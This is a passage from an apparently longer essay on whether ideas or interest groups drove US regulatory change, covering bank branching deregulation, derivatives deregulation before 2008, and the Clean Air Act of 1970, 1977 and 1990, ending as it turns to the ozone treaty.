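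The dates broadly fit this explanation, since 24 of the 36 states that deregulated did so between 1985 and 1991. Kroszner and Strahan add that concern for the public is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the states lifted the limits just as customers were finding ways around them. That argument has less force against the view that ideas drove deregulation. Critics of airline regulation had made their case for decades before politicians acted on it, and a similar delay in banking would not show that legislators were indifferent to the public.

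A comparison between states cannot settle whether ideas or interests drove deregulation. A change that affects every state equally raises the hazard rate everywhere, and the model treats it as an effect of time. The model therefore cannot separate the effects of cash machines, new expert opinion and the national reaction against regulation. Kroszner and Strahan accept that a broad change in ideology could explain why the hazard rate rose. Their results can help explain why New York acted before Iowa, but not why so many states acted in the 1980s and almost none in the 1950s.

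Bank failures may also have led states to deregulate, partly by changing beliefs. Failures rose from an average of six a year in the early 1970s to 179 a year in the late 1980s. Kroszner and Strahan cite the economist Edward Kane's argument that the public learned from these failures how costly it was to insure banks that could not spread their risks across regions. Failures within a state did not lead it to deregulate earlier, but deposit insurance was federal, so taxpayers everywhere shared the cost and could learn the same lesson. Other legislators had local reasons. According to a newspaper report that Kroszner and Strahan quote, West Virginia's legislature voted in 1984 to lift most of its limits because the state had the country's highest unemployment and needed new industry.

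### Congress and the terms of the 1994 law

The Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994 let banks buy banks in any state and, from June 1997, merge them into a single network of branches. By 1994 nearly every state had relaxed its own limits, and little opposition remained in Congress. Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 693* gives the Senate's final vote as 94 to 4, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* lists all four opponents as Democrats.

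A vote this lopsided cannot show which interests mattered, so Kroszner and Strahan analysed an earlier one. In November 1991 the House voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to allow interstate branching, although it later defeated the bill containing the amendment. A one-standard-deviation rise in small banks' share of assets in a representative's state lowered the chance of a yes vote by about 17 percentage points. A larger insurance industry lowered it by about 13 points where banks could sell insurance. Kroszner and Strahan call the small-bank share the most important interest-group influence. But Democrats were about 35 points less likely than Republicans to vote yes, a difference about twice as large as the small-bank effect.

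In *Obstacles to Optimal Policy* (2000), Kroszner and Strahan studied congressional votes on three amendments connected with a 1991 law on deposit insurance. To measure ideology, they added the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave members of Congress. Interest groups explained more of the voting on two of the amendments, and political factors such as ideology and party explained more on the third. The scores don't measure belief alone, because they are based on past votes, which also reflect constituents' interests. But leaving them out can also mislead. Kroszner and Strahan report that when two political scientists added ideology to a study of the votes on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, economic interests appeared much less influential.

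The small banks were organised and lost from the reform, but large banks had wanted it, so the small banks' defeat is ordinary interest-group politics. States also usually let outside banks enter a town by buying a local bank before they let them open new branches there. This softened the loss, because the local bank's owners could recover some of the value of their lost monopoly in the sale price.

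The 1994 Act left small banks several ways to slow their rivals, as Johnson and Rice (2007) explain in *Assessing a Decade of Interstate Bank Branching*. A state could opt out of interstate branching before June 1997. It could also bar outside banks from opening new branches or buying single ones, and set a minimum age of up to five years for any bank they bought. With these limits in place, an entrant had to buy a whole established bank. Associations of small banks lobbied states to opt out, and opponents of branching argued that it would drain deposits from small towns to lend to large clients in financial centres. Only Texas and Montana opted out, and both later reversed the decision. Colorado's legislature voted to opt out, but the governor vetoed the bill.

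The less visible restrictions lasted longer. In 1997, thirty states required a bank to be at least five years old before an out-of-state bank could acquire it, and 24 still did in 2005. Yet the number of branches owned by out-of-state banks rose from 62 in 1994 to 24,728 in 2005, when they made up 40 percent of all bank branches in the country.

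## Derivatives deregulation before the 2008 crisis

Large banks wanted to end the branching limits and small banks wanted to keep them, so researchers could compare states where the balance between the two differed. In the derivatives market of the 1990s, by contrast, the big financial firms wanted the government to stay out, and most senior officials believed it should. Because the firms' interests and the officials' beliefs favored the same policy, it is hard to tell which decided the outcome.

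A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of a commodity. Two parties negotiate an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange.

*Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis* (Mahoney 2018) gives the example of two banks that each hold a $1 million loan, one earning fixed interest and the other floating. If each would prefer the other's income, they can swap the interest payments and keep the loans. The $1 million is the contract's notional value, which is far more than either bank stands to lose. In mid-1997 the main types of these contracts had a notional value of $28.7 trillion but a market value of only about $860 billion.

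### Born's questions

A 1974 law required futures contracts, which fix a price now for delivery later, to trade on exchanges under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Nobody had settled whether swaps counted as futures. In January 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps that sophisticated parties negotiated individually, but kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. The market grew quickly and attracted less experienced customers. Congress's audit office identified 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives. Brooksley Born, who became the CFTC's chair in 1996, wanted to ask whether the exemption still made sense.

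Born raised the idea at a meeting with other regulators in April 1998. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes notes taken at the meeting. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, who had spent most of his career at Goldman Sachs, said that the financial community was "petrified". He also said that he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, feared that the business would move to London.

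On May 7, the CFTC published its questions in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). It asked for comments on clearing, capital, reporting and sales practices, invited evidence for looser rules as well as stricter ones, and wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind". The same day, Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, announced their "grave concerns". In June they asked Congress to stop the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps.

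In July, Rubin's deputy, the economist Lawrence Summers, argued in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee* that the CFTC's questions alone could do damage. If swaps were futures, swaps based on certain securities would be illegal, because the CFTC had no power to exempt them. By implying that it had authority over the market, the CFTC had therefore cast doubt on existing contracts. Summers also said, based on what market participants had told the Treasury, that business was starting to move abroad. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, objected in an email that by this argument officials could never discuss regulating any market, and that without a better justification it "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation".

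In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. Born (2011) reports in *Foreword* that it held derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for fourteen of the fund's trading partners to rescue it. A few weeks later Congress barred the CFTC from acting on over-the-counter derivatives for six months.

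Born left office in June 1999. That November the President's Working Group, a committee of the top financial regulators, recommended excluding much of the trade in financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts illegal. According to Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, the Act ended a long-standing requirement that new financial products serve the public interest. Congress put both the 1998 ban and the 2000 Act into large spending laws, so researchers have no separate final vote to analyse, unlike for bank branching.

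### How much the Act changed

The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008. These derivatives included credit default swaps, in which one party collects regular premiums and pays out if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG sold $79 billion of this protection on risky mortgage securities and set aside no reserves because it never expected to pay. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

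Mahoney thinks the Act gets too much of the blame. Lawyers in the mid-1990s would already have told a banker that a credit default swap did not need to trade on an exchange or be registered as a security. They would have added that the fraud provisions of the futures law "probably" did not apply, and the Act only made that certain. Mahoney also doubts that Born's review would have led to strict rules, or that strict rules would have prevented the crisis, since the banks lost most heavily on mortgages. The growth figures also exaggerate the size of the market, because a $10 million trade that passes through three dealers can appear as $40 million.

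Mahoney is convincing on what the law allowed in 2000. But he accepts that the Act kept the CFTC from reconsidering its position, as dealers feared it would. Congress repealed little in 2000, but it blocked a possible safety rule before anyone had drafted one. If that rule had required collateral at the start of each contract, it would probably have limited how much protection AIG could sell.

### The money

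In *13 Bankers* (2010), the economist Simon Johnson and the law professor James Kwak argued that a few very large banks had gained control over financial policy. They traced this power to campaign money, the movement of people between Wall Street and government, and the prestige of the idea that free financial markets are good for everyone. The best-known interest-group account of the crisis therefore also relies on the influence of an idea.

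The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, counted $2.7 billion of federal lobbying by the financial sector between 1999 and 2008, and more than $1 billion in campaign contributions. These totals are weak evidence about the 2000 Act, because eight of the ten years came after it and only part of the money concerned derivatives. The structure of the derivatives market is better evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* mentions that the market depended on a dozen or so major dealers, and Olson's theory predicts that such a small group will organise easily.

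No group organised in support of regulating derivatives. Mutual funds bought derivatives and might have wanted protection from dealers. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), however, their trade association, the Investment Company Institute, asked the CFTC to consider any new rules very carefully. The futures exchanges competed with the dealers and faced stricter rules, which the 2000 Act also loosened.

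Two statistical studies measure political influence on finance more directly, though neither deals with derivatives. Igan, Mishra and Tressel's *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011) combined lenders' lobbying records with data on their mortgages. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied more on mortgage issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending also grew faster, as did the share of loans they sold to investors as securities. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. The lobbying lenders' shares did unusually badly when Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced the bailout. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

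Lobbying may have kept the rules loose enough for risky lending. *Seven Questions about Political Influence and the Financial Crisis* cites a newspaper report that two large lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent millions between 2002 and 2006 to defeat laws against predatory loans. But lenders that already planned to make risky loans had the most reason to lobby, so the lobbying may not have caused the lending. Size could explain both the lobbying and the bailouts, because large lenders can afford lobbyists and governments hesitate to let them fail.

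In *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010) studied how House members voted on two laws in 2008, one to help homeowners avoid foreclosure and one to bail out the financial system. Members with more mortgage defaults among their constituents were more likely to support the foreclosure law, and members who had received more contributions from the financial industry were more likely to support the bailout. Conservative members responded less to both defaults and contributions.

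The bailout vote separates the influence of money from that of belief better than anything in the 1990s, because the banks wanted public money and giving it to them conflicted with free-market principles. Contributions seem to have influenced votes, but less among members with strong convictions. Banks may also have given money to members who already agreed with them, which would make contributions look more influential than they were. In 2000, free-market principles were consistent with what the banks wanted, so members who wanted the banks' money and members who distrusted regulators both had reason to support the Act.

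### The beliefs

Summers's testimony illustrates Rodrik's point that lobbies have to appeal to the public interest. He told senators that derivatives helped ordinary companies manage risk, and that uncertainty was already depriving farm businesses of customised contracts. He said governments regulate financial instruments to protect small investors and to prevent manipulation. He argued that neither reason seemed to apply, because the parties were mostly large institutions and nobody could corner the supply of interest rates.

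This was a good argument about the people who signed the contracts. It applied much less to everyone else, who would suffer if several large institutions failed together, although Summers did acknowledge questions about whether derivatives could worsen a market crash. Officials could repeat the argument in good conscience, which made it more useful to the dealers than simply asking for a favour.

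In *From bombs to boons* (2020), the political scientist Erin Lockwood uses American regulatory documents, mostly from 1985 to 2007, to trace how this view took hold. In the early 1990s regulators worried that derivatives could spread a crisis from one firm to another. By the end of the decade they described derivatives as a way to distribute risk efficiently. The bankruptcy of Orange County, California, and the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management did not reverse the change. Lockwood does not claim to know what officials privately thought, and notes that they drew on reports from industry bodies. The study therefore shows which beliefs prevailed, but not how far the industry was responsible for them.

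In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people in their social circle. He draws on experiments in which participants gave more money to members of their own group, even when researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily, and made better offers to players whom researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz.

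In finance, each of these influences favoured the banks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Finance was rich and glamorous, and Nobel laureates backed its mathematics. Kwak also describes a bank executive who, in 2010, mistook a visitor for one of the staff setting up the new consumer protection bureau and introduced himself. "No, I'm one of you," said the visitor, who worked for the bank's existing regulator.

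Kwak does not think that cultural capture was the main cause of deregulation. People have always deferred to status and friendship, so these influences alone cannot explain why the rules loosened when they did. He suggests that these influences became stronger as finance grew more complicated and better paid, since officials who cannot assess an argument are more likely to rely on their opinion of the person making it. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards could also appoint people who already distrusted regulation.

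### Capture or honest agreement

Kwak concedes that proof will usually be impossible, because an official always has some respectable reason for a decision. Some evidence would still help. Officials with the same training but different ties to the industry might reach different conclusions, suggesting that the ties mattered. Officials might accept an argument from a banker after rejecting an equally good one from a consumer group. Their diaries might show that they rarely met anyone who disagreed. Officials who were honestly persuaded should also become less confident when the facts turn against their view, while those swayed by prestige can go on believing it.

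By that last standard, the reaction to Long-Term Capital Management looks suspicious. The fund was the kind of sophisticated institution that Summers had said could look after itself, yet its near-failure changed nobody's recommendation. A sincere believer could have answered that private firms, not taxpayers, paid for the rescue. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Summers was among those who criticised him, although Rajan was one of the world's leading finance scholars.

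The individuals also differed in their motives. Greenspan had argued publicly for years that markets police themselves, and honest conviction explains his position well enough. Rubin later told the inquiry commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition was "insurmountable". This was a convenient claim to make after the crisis, though the notes from April 1998 partly support it. If it is true, he gave way to pressure without needing to be persuaded. Born came from a large corporate law firm but still broke with her colleagues. She later said that some of them were free-market purists and that others wanted to keep the big banks happy.

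### After the crisis

In 1997 Greenspan said that "the self-interest of market participants generates private market regulation". In October 2008 he told a House committee that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. That month he still maintained that regulating derivatives would not have prevented the crisis. Lincoln's *Forgotten Lessons of Deregulation* also lists Bill Clinton and, with more reservations, two former Treasury secretaries among those who came to regret the policy.

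Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 reversed much of the 2000 Act. It requires traders to report their contracts and to put standardised swaps through clearinghouses, which guarantee payment to both sides and collect collateral from them. The dealers fought the wider law hard. The Center for Public Integrity's *Money and Democracy* counts 38 lobbyists for Citigroup alone. The dealers had more at stake than in 2000 because the market had grown, but the law still passed.

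That is some of the best evidence for ideas in this case, but the crisis changed more than beliefs. Millions of voters had lost jobs or homes and had a reason to be angry. Clearinghouses and exchanges also stood to gain business from the new rules, so the winning side included an organised group. Companies outside finance that use swaps to hedge business risks obtained an exemption from clearing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* explains.

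Public attention faded once the CFTC began to write the detailed rules. Early in 2011 its chairman, Gary Gensler, said that more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations. *Wall Street Money in Politics* (2018), by Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that wants stricter rules, puts the financial sector's spending on lobbying and campaigns in 2017 at $719 million. Most of that year's policy fights, however, were about taxes, consumer protection and bank supervision rather than derivatives.

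Congress and the regulators later loosened parts of Title VII. One section would have made banks move their riskier swaps out of the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits. Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, again in a spending law. The New York Times had reported the year before that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to do this. In 2018 the CFTC cancelled a plan to lower the amount of swap dealing a firm can do each year without registering from $8 billion to $3 billion. In 2020 bank regulators largely stopped requiring banks to collect initial collateral from their own affiliates. The central requirements for clearing and reporting stayed in place.

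## American clean air law, 1965–1990

Congress passed major clean air laws in 1970, 1977 and 1990, and the balance between ideas and interests was different each time. In 1970 it imposed costly deadlines on the car industry, although no rival industry had asked for them. In 1977 eastern coal producers used an environmental rule to protect their market. In 1990 a new kind of regulation, the tradable pollution permit, helped end a decade of deadlock over acid rain. Because all three laws deal with air pollution, they are easier to compare with one another than with airline or bank deregulation.

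### The carmakers and the California exception

Federal law on air pollution began in 1955 with money for research. A 1965 law authorised national emission standards for new cars, and a 1967 law barred every state except California from setting its own. Ahlers (2015) argues in *Origins of the Clean Air Act* that these laws provided the framework for the better-known Act of 1970.

Environmental campaigners had hardly organised in Washington by then, so it is not obvious why Congress acted. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that carmakers and soft coal producers, both well organised in Washington, wanted federal law because campaigners had begun to win in some states and cities. California required exhaust controls on new cars from the 1966 model year, and other states were considering their own. Producers of soft coal, which is often high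 in sulphur, faced limits on the sulphur in fuel in cities such as New York. Both industries turned to Congress to escape or weaken these rules.

A company might ask for federal regulation to avoid having to meet different state rules. Suppose five states are about to adopt different emission standards, and building cars to each one would cost a carmaker $50 million. Meeting all five would cost $250 million, so the carmaker would gain from a single federal standard that cost $100 million, even if that standard were stricter than any of the five.

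The argument fits cars better than coal. The 1967 law overrode state car standards, as the carmakers wanted, but left states free to set stricter limits on power plants. The threat of strict state rules was also uneven. Andreen (2012) found that state and local controls before 1970 were fragmentary and mostly ineffective, and that sulphur dioxide pollution was getting much worse. But California alone was enough to worry the carmakers, because it was the largest market in the country. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, suggests that older industrial states also had a reason to want federal law. They were already moving towards regulation, and they gained an advantage if Congress imposed minimum standards on their less developed rivals.

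California's members of Congress insisted on keeping their state's standards, and the 1967 law gave the state an exception, usually called the California waiver. A state that had regulated car exhaust before March 1966 could ask the federal government for permission to set stricter standards than the national ones, and only California qualified. Federal officials could refuse only if California did not need the stricter standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if carmakers had too little time to comply. In 1977 Congress let other states choose between California's standards and the federal ones. Engel's *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* presents this arrangement as a model for sharing power between the federal government and the states.

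The carmakers therefore had to design for at most two standards instead of fifty. They still disliked the second one, and in the D.C. Circuit's 1979 *American Motors Corporation* case, the company challenged federal permission for California to apply stricter standards to the cars it made. But states kept a way to go further than Congress. Sponsors of a federal override of state AI laws would have to decide whether to allow the same.

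### Muskie, Nixon and the 1970 Act

Public concern about pollution rose sharply at the end of the 1960s, and some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution, was a likely opponent for President Richard Nixon in 1972. According to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016), Nixon did not want to leave the issue to Muskie and tried to look even more protective of the environment. He promised Congress the "most comprehensive and costly" pollution programme in the country's history.

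Elliott, Ackerman and Millian call this a politicians' dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose each man could back a moderate law or a strict one. If both backed the moderate law, they would share the credit and keep industry's goodwill. But each would do better by backing the strict law, whatever the other did. If his rival backed the moderate law, he would win the environmental vote, and if his rival backed the strict one, he would avoid losing it.

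The 1970 Clean Air Act required a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 1975. Carmakers objected that they could not invent the equipment or change their production lines in time, according to a newspaper report reprinted in the Congressional Record. The Senate still passed the bill unanimously, and the House passed it by 374 votes to 1, according to *Was the Environmental Protection Agency run by 'zealots' in the early-70s?* (Indie Auto, 2024). *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels et al., 2020) describes a sense of urgency in both parties. *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (Legal Planet, 2020) reports that Nixon considered a veto because of the car standards, but his aides persuaded him to sign and seek amendments later.

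This is good evidence that ideas drive adoption. The air had been dirty for decades, and neither the carmakers' costs nor their skill at lobbying had changed much since 1967. But voters had come to care more about pollution, which gave two ambitious politicians a reason to respond. Both acted out of self-interest, but they were competing for votes rather than serving an organised group.

The carmakers had more success resisting the requirements once the public's attention had moved on. By June 1973, Muskie was complaining to the Senate about the industry's national campaign to change them (Muskie 1973, *The 1970 Clean Air Act*). Officials and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, and new cars did not meet the original targets for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide until around 1981.

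The Act was also much easier on old power plants than on new cars. New coal plants could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in their fuel. Congress left existing plants to the states, whose limits varied widely and rarely came close to the federal limit for new plants. In *Grandfathering Coal* (2016), Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke blame this exemption for the Act's failure to reach its health goals, because it gave utilities a reason to keep old plants running. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), report that 83 percent of power-plant sulphur dioxide in 1985 still came from plants that did not meet the limit for new plants.

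### The scrubber rule of 1977

A utility could meet the limit for new plants by burning low-sulphur coal, much of which came from Wyoming and Montana, or by burning high-sulphur coal and fitting a scrubber, a large chemical plant that removes sulphur dioxide from the flue gas. Scrubbers were expensive, and American Electric Power, the country's largest private utility company, spent $3.5 million on advertisements against them, according to *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*. But if utilities chose low-sulphur coal instead, the high-sulphur mines of the Midwest and Appalachia would lose customers.

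In 1977 Congress required new coal plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide their fuel would otherwise produce. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the detailed rule in 1979. A plant could either remove 90 percent and stay under the old limit of 1.2 pounds, or remove 70 percent and emit less than 0.6 pounds.

An eastern coal might produce 8 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu and a western coal 0.8. A scrubber that removes 90 percent would bring the eastern coal down to 0.8 pounds, which satisfies the rule. A new plant burning the western coal would start at 0.8 pounds but still have to remove 70 percent, which would bring it to 0.24. Before 1977 a utility could avoid buying a scrubber by burning the western coal. Under the rule it had to buy one for either coal, so a plant in Ohio had little reason to pay for coal from Wyoming.

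Crandall's *An Acid Test for Congress?* (1984) identifies three groups behind the rule. Coal states wanted to keep their customers. Old industrial states wanted to slow the movement of factories to the South and West, where most new power plants would be built. A 1978 EPA study estimated that the rule could raise electricity rates by 11 percent in the Southwest but by only 0.3 percent in the industrial Midwest. Environmentalists wanted tighter standards, and they trusted scrubbers because a utility could not falsely claim to have installed a $200 million machine. Many of them also wanted to protect the clear air of the West from the new plants.

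This was a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition, and the text of the law shows what the coal producers gained. A limit on emissions alone would have given the environmentalists cleaner plants, but it would have left clean coal with its advantage, which the percentage requirement removed. Section 125 also allowed the government to make plants burn local coal to protect local jobs. The Environmental Law Reporter (1979) describes how a Kentucky coal company, whose miners were down to three days' work a week, sued over section 125 because Ohio's utilities might have to stop buying its coal.

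Ackerman and Hassler made the episode famous in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). According to Brady's (1982) review, their main complaint was that Congress told the EPA which method to use instead of setting a goal and letting the agency find the best way to reach it. They thought the rule would cost the public tens of billions of dollars. Washing coal before burning it could remove 20 to 40 percent of the emissions much more cheaply, but officials never seriously considered it. They also argued that costly new plants would lead utilities to run their old ones for longer, worsening the air in parts of the East.

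In *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981), Smith and Randle disputed the environmental part of this argument. Both had worked on the issue at the EPA but wrote in a private capacity. They pointed out that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly analysed the EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required every plant to remove 90 percent. The EPA projected that by 1995 the proposal would raise emissions in the industrial Midwest by 171,000 tons a year, while the final rule would lower them by 186,000. Across the country, the final rule would cut emissions by 14 percent compared with the old limit. These figures assumed that a new, cheaper type of scrubber would work as hoped. With the older type, emissions in the Midwest would have risen slightly.

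The dispute leaves the environmental result uncertain, but eastern coal clearly gained a great deal from the percentage requirement. Smith and Randle mention in their own footnotes that a simple low limit on emissions, with no percentage requirement, would have cost almost the same and cut pollution by nearly the same amount. The requirement therefore did little for the air that a simple limit could not have done.

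### Ten years of deadlock

Acid rain became a political issue after 1977. Sulphur dioxide from power plants turns into acid in the atmosphere and can fall hundreds of miles away. Canada and the north-eastern states complained about damage to their lakes and forests. Most of the emissions came from old plants in the Midwest, so any effective law had to impose costs on the states that had gained from the scrubber rule.

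The 1980s therefore show how the environmentalists fared without the coal producers. They had much the same arguments and more public support, but no acid rain law passed. High-sulphur coal states opposed any new controls. Several bills included a national tax on electricity to spread the cost, but western states refused to pay for cleaning up plants elsewhere. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader in the Senate, blocked the bills there. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the responsible House committee, blocked them because he expected any new clean air law to tighten the car standards too. President Ronald Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general.

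Crandall concluded in 1984 that no coalition could be built for an acid rain law and that one was very unlikely to pass. This prediction, which followed from the interest-group account, held for six years, until Congress passed such a law in 1990. Crandall also found that the Senate bill of that period placed lighter requirements on states with members on the committee that wrote it.

### How tradable allowances work

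Economists had long suggested using markets to control pollution. *A Review of Markets for Clean Air* (Cramton 2000) cites the advice in J. H. Dales's 1968 book *Pollution, Property, and Prices* that policymakers should use a market wherever one is feasible. Governments mostly ignored this advice for two decades. In 1988 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, circulated a plan to use tradable permits against acid rain. George Bush, who won the presidency that year, had promised to be an environmental president and to look for market solutions. His administration adopted the idea with little internal argument, partly because it hoped the group's support would protect it from other environmentalists who distrusted markets.

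The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments set a cap of about 9 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year for power plants from 2000 onwards. An allowance gives its holder the right to emit one ton, in the year of issue or any later year. The EPA issues allowances free to each generating unit, using a formula based on past fuel use, and anyone may buy and sell them. Continuous monitors measure each unit's emissions. Within thirty days after the year ends, the unit must hand over enough allowances to cover its emissions or pay a large penalty.

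A unit that burned 20 trillion Btu of coal a year in the late 1980s and emitted 4 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu would have emitted 40,000 tons a year. From 1995 to 1999, when the law covered only the dirtiest 261 units, the basic formula allowed 2.5 pounds per million Btu, which would have given this unit 25,000 allowances a year. From 2000 the formula allowed 1.2 pounds, which would have given it 12,000.

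Trading allowances lowers the total cost of cutting emissions. Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and each receive 6,000 allowances. One can cut its emissions for $100 a ton and the other for $500. If each cuts 4,000 tons, the first spends $400,000 and the second $2 million. If instead the first cuts 8,000 tons for $800,000 and sells its 4,000 spare allowances to the second for $300 each, it makes a profit of $400,000. The second pays $1.2 million and cuts nothing. Each plant is $800,000 better off than without the trade, and total emissions are the same.

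The system also made compensation easier. The government expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, and the cap stayed the same no matter who received them. Members of Congress could therefore compensate a utility by giving it more allowances, without a visible tax or more total pollution. They protected the cap with a clause called the ratchet, which scaled down nearly all the allocations if their total was too high. Under the ratchet, each state's gain came at the expense of the others.

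### Who got the allowances

Joskow and Schmalensee compared the allowances that each state received with what it would have got under simpler rules. Schmalensee had helped to prepare and negotiate the administration's proposals, and Joskow had advised the EPA on carrying out the law. Because Congress never voted separately on the allocation, they also simulated votes between it and plausible alternatives, and found that it would have won.

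Congress plainly wrote some clauses for particular companies. One applied to utilities that supplied electricity, steam and natural gas to a city and one neighbouring county, a description that fit Consolidated Edison in New York. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois received 200,000 extra allowances a year until 1999. Congress also set aside 3.5 million allowances to reward utilities that installed scrubbers instead of switching to cleaner coal.

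Overall, the old coal coalition did badly. After 2000, states with high emissions and many high-sulphur miners received fewer allowances than they would have under several simpler rules. States with a close presidential vote in 1988 or a close governor's race in 1990 did better. Seats on the responsible committees mostly made no measurable difference. Joskow and Schmalensee also tried simple models that paired one measure of dirtiness with one of political weight. These explained only 18 to 40 percent of the variation between states, depending on the variables chosen. They concluded that the outcome looked more like a bargain among a majority than a victory for a narrow interest.

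Rodrik lists tradable permits among the new ideas that can break a political deadlock, and the case partly supports him. The national electricity tax was meant to share the cost, but western states had rejected it for years. Allowances shared the cost in a way those states could accept, because the clean ones also received a bonus.

But Rodrik's argument works best when a new idea lets the powerful keep what they have, as it did in Chinese farm reform. By 1990 the strongest opponents of acid rain controls had lost much of their power. George Mitchell of Maine, who had long wanted the controls, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader, and Bush replaced Reagan. The number of miners in eastern coal mines fell from 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. The share of Americans who agreed that environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, also rose from 45 percent in 1981 to 80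 percent in 1989. Some acid rain law would probably have passed by the early 1990s without the trading plan, but the plan made the law cheaper and the majority easier to assemble.

Scientific research had much less effect. Congress spent about $600 million on a national programme to study acid rain, but Joskow and Schmalensee found that the research had no visible influence on the 1990 debates. Legislators instead used the proposal that specified what a bill should contain.

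The SO2 allowance trading programme cut emissions at a low cost, and Burtraw and Swift (1996), in *A New Standard of Performance*, judged it had outperformed traditional regulation. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, add that some of the savings came from the earlier deregulation of the railways, which had other aims but made western coal cheaper to transport. They also think the government "did the right thing for the wrong reason", since most of the benefit turned out to be better human health rather than healthier lakes.

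### The four tests

| Test | 1965–1970 | 1977 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | State rules moved the carmakers in the 1960s; voters' concern moved Congress in 1970 | Clean western coal had begun to threaten eastern mines | Leaders, jobs, opinion and the trading plan all changed within a few years |
| Losers | Carmakers, with no rival industry on the other side | Western coal and fast-growing states, to organised eastern rivals | High-sulphur coal states, with partial compensation |
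| Variation | California acted first | Support followed region and industry | Allocations only loosely followed political weight |
| Fine print | Hard on new cars, easy on old power plants | A percentage requirement that protected eastern coal | A firm cap with many small favours |

The carmakers' defeat in 1970 is stronger evidence for the role of ideas than trucking deregulation, from which shippers stood to gain through cheaper freight. The main reason for caution is that later delays reduced the carmakers' loss, though the companies eventually had to meet most of the standards.

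Both ideas and interests can explain California's early start on regulating car exhaust. Los Angeles had severe smog, and in the early 1950s a Californian chemist, Arie Haagen-Smit, had shown that car exhaust helped cause it. Strict standards also cost California relatively little, because most of the companies that would have to redesign their cars were in Michigan.

The votes in the 1970s are ambiguous too. Crandall found that support for strict controls came mostly from richer, slow-growing states in the Northeast and industrial Midwest, and he read this as a defence against competition from the South and West. But richer voters may simply care more about the environment. The percentage requirement is harder to explain by environmental concern, because it increased costs most where the coal was already clean.

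That requirement also outlasted the coalition behind it. Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming, a state that produced and burned low-sulphur coal, obtained a clause in the 1990 law that was supposed to repeal the requirement. The clause gave the EPA three years to write a new standard, but no new plant could emit more than the old standard would have allowed. Since the old standard always required plants to remove some of the sulphur, new plants could comply only by fitting a scrubber. By January 1998 the EPA still had not issued a new standard.

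## The treaty to protect the ozone layer

The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which protected eastern coal, also let the EPA regulate any substance likely to damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Ten years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Scholars who stress ideas credit the scientists who discovered the danger, while those who stress interests credit DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, which first fought limits and then supported them. Which explanation is better depends largely on what had changed by the time DuPont switched sides.

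### From a hypothesis to a ban

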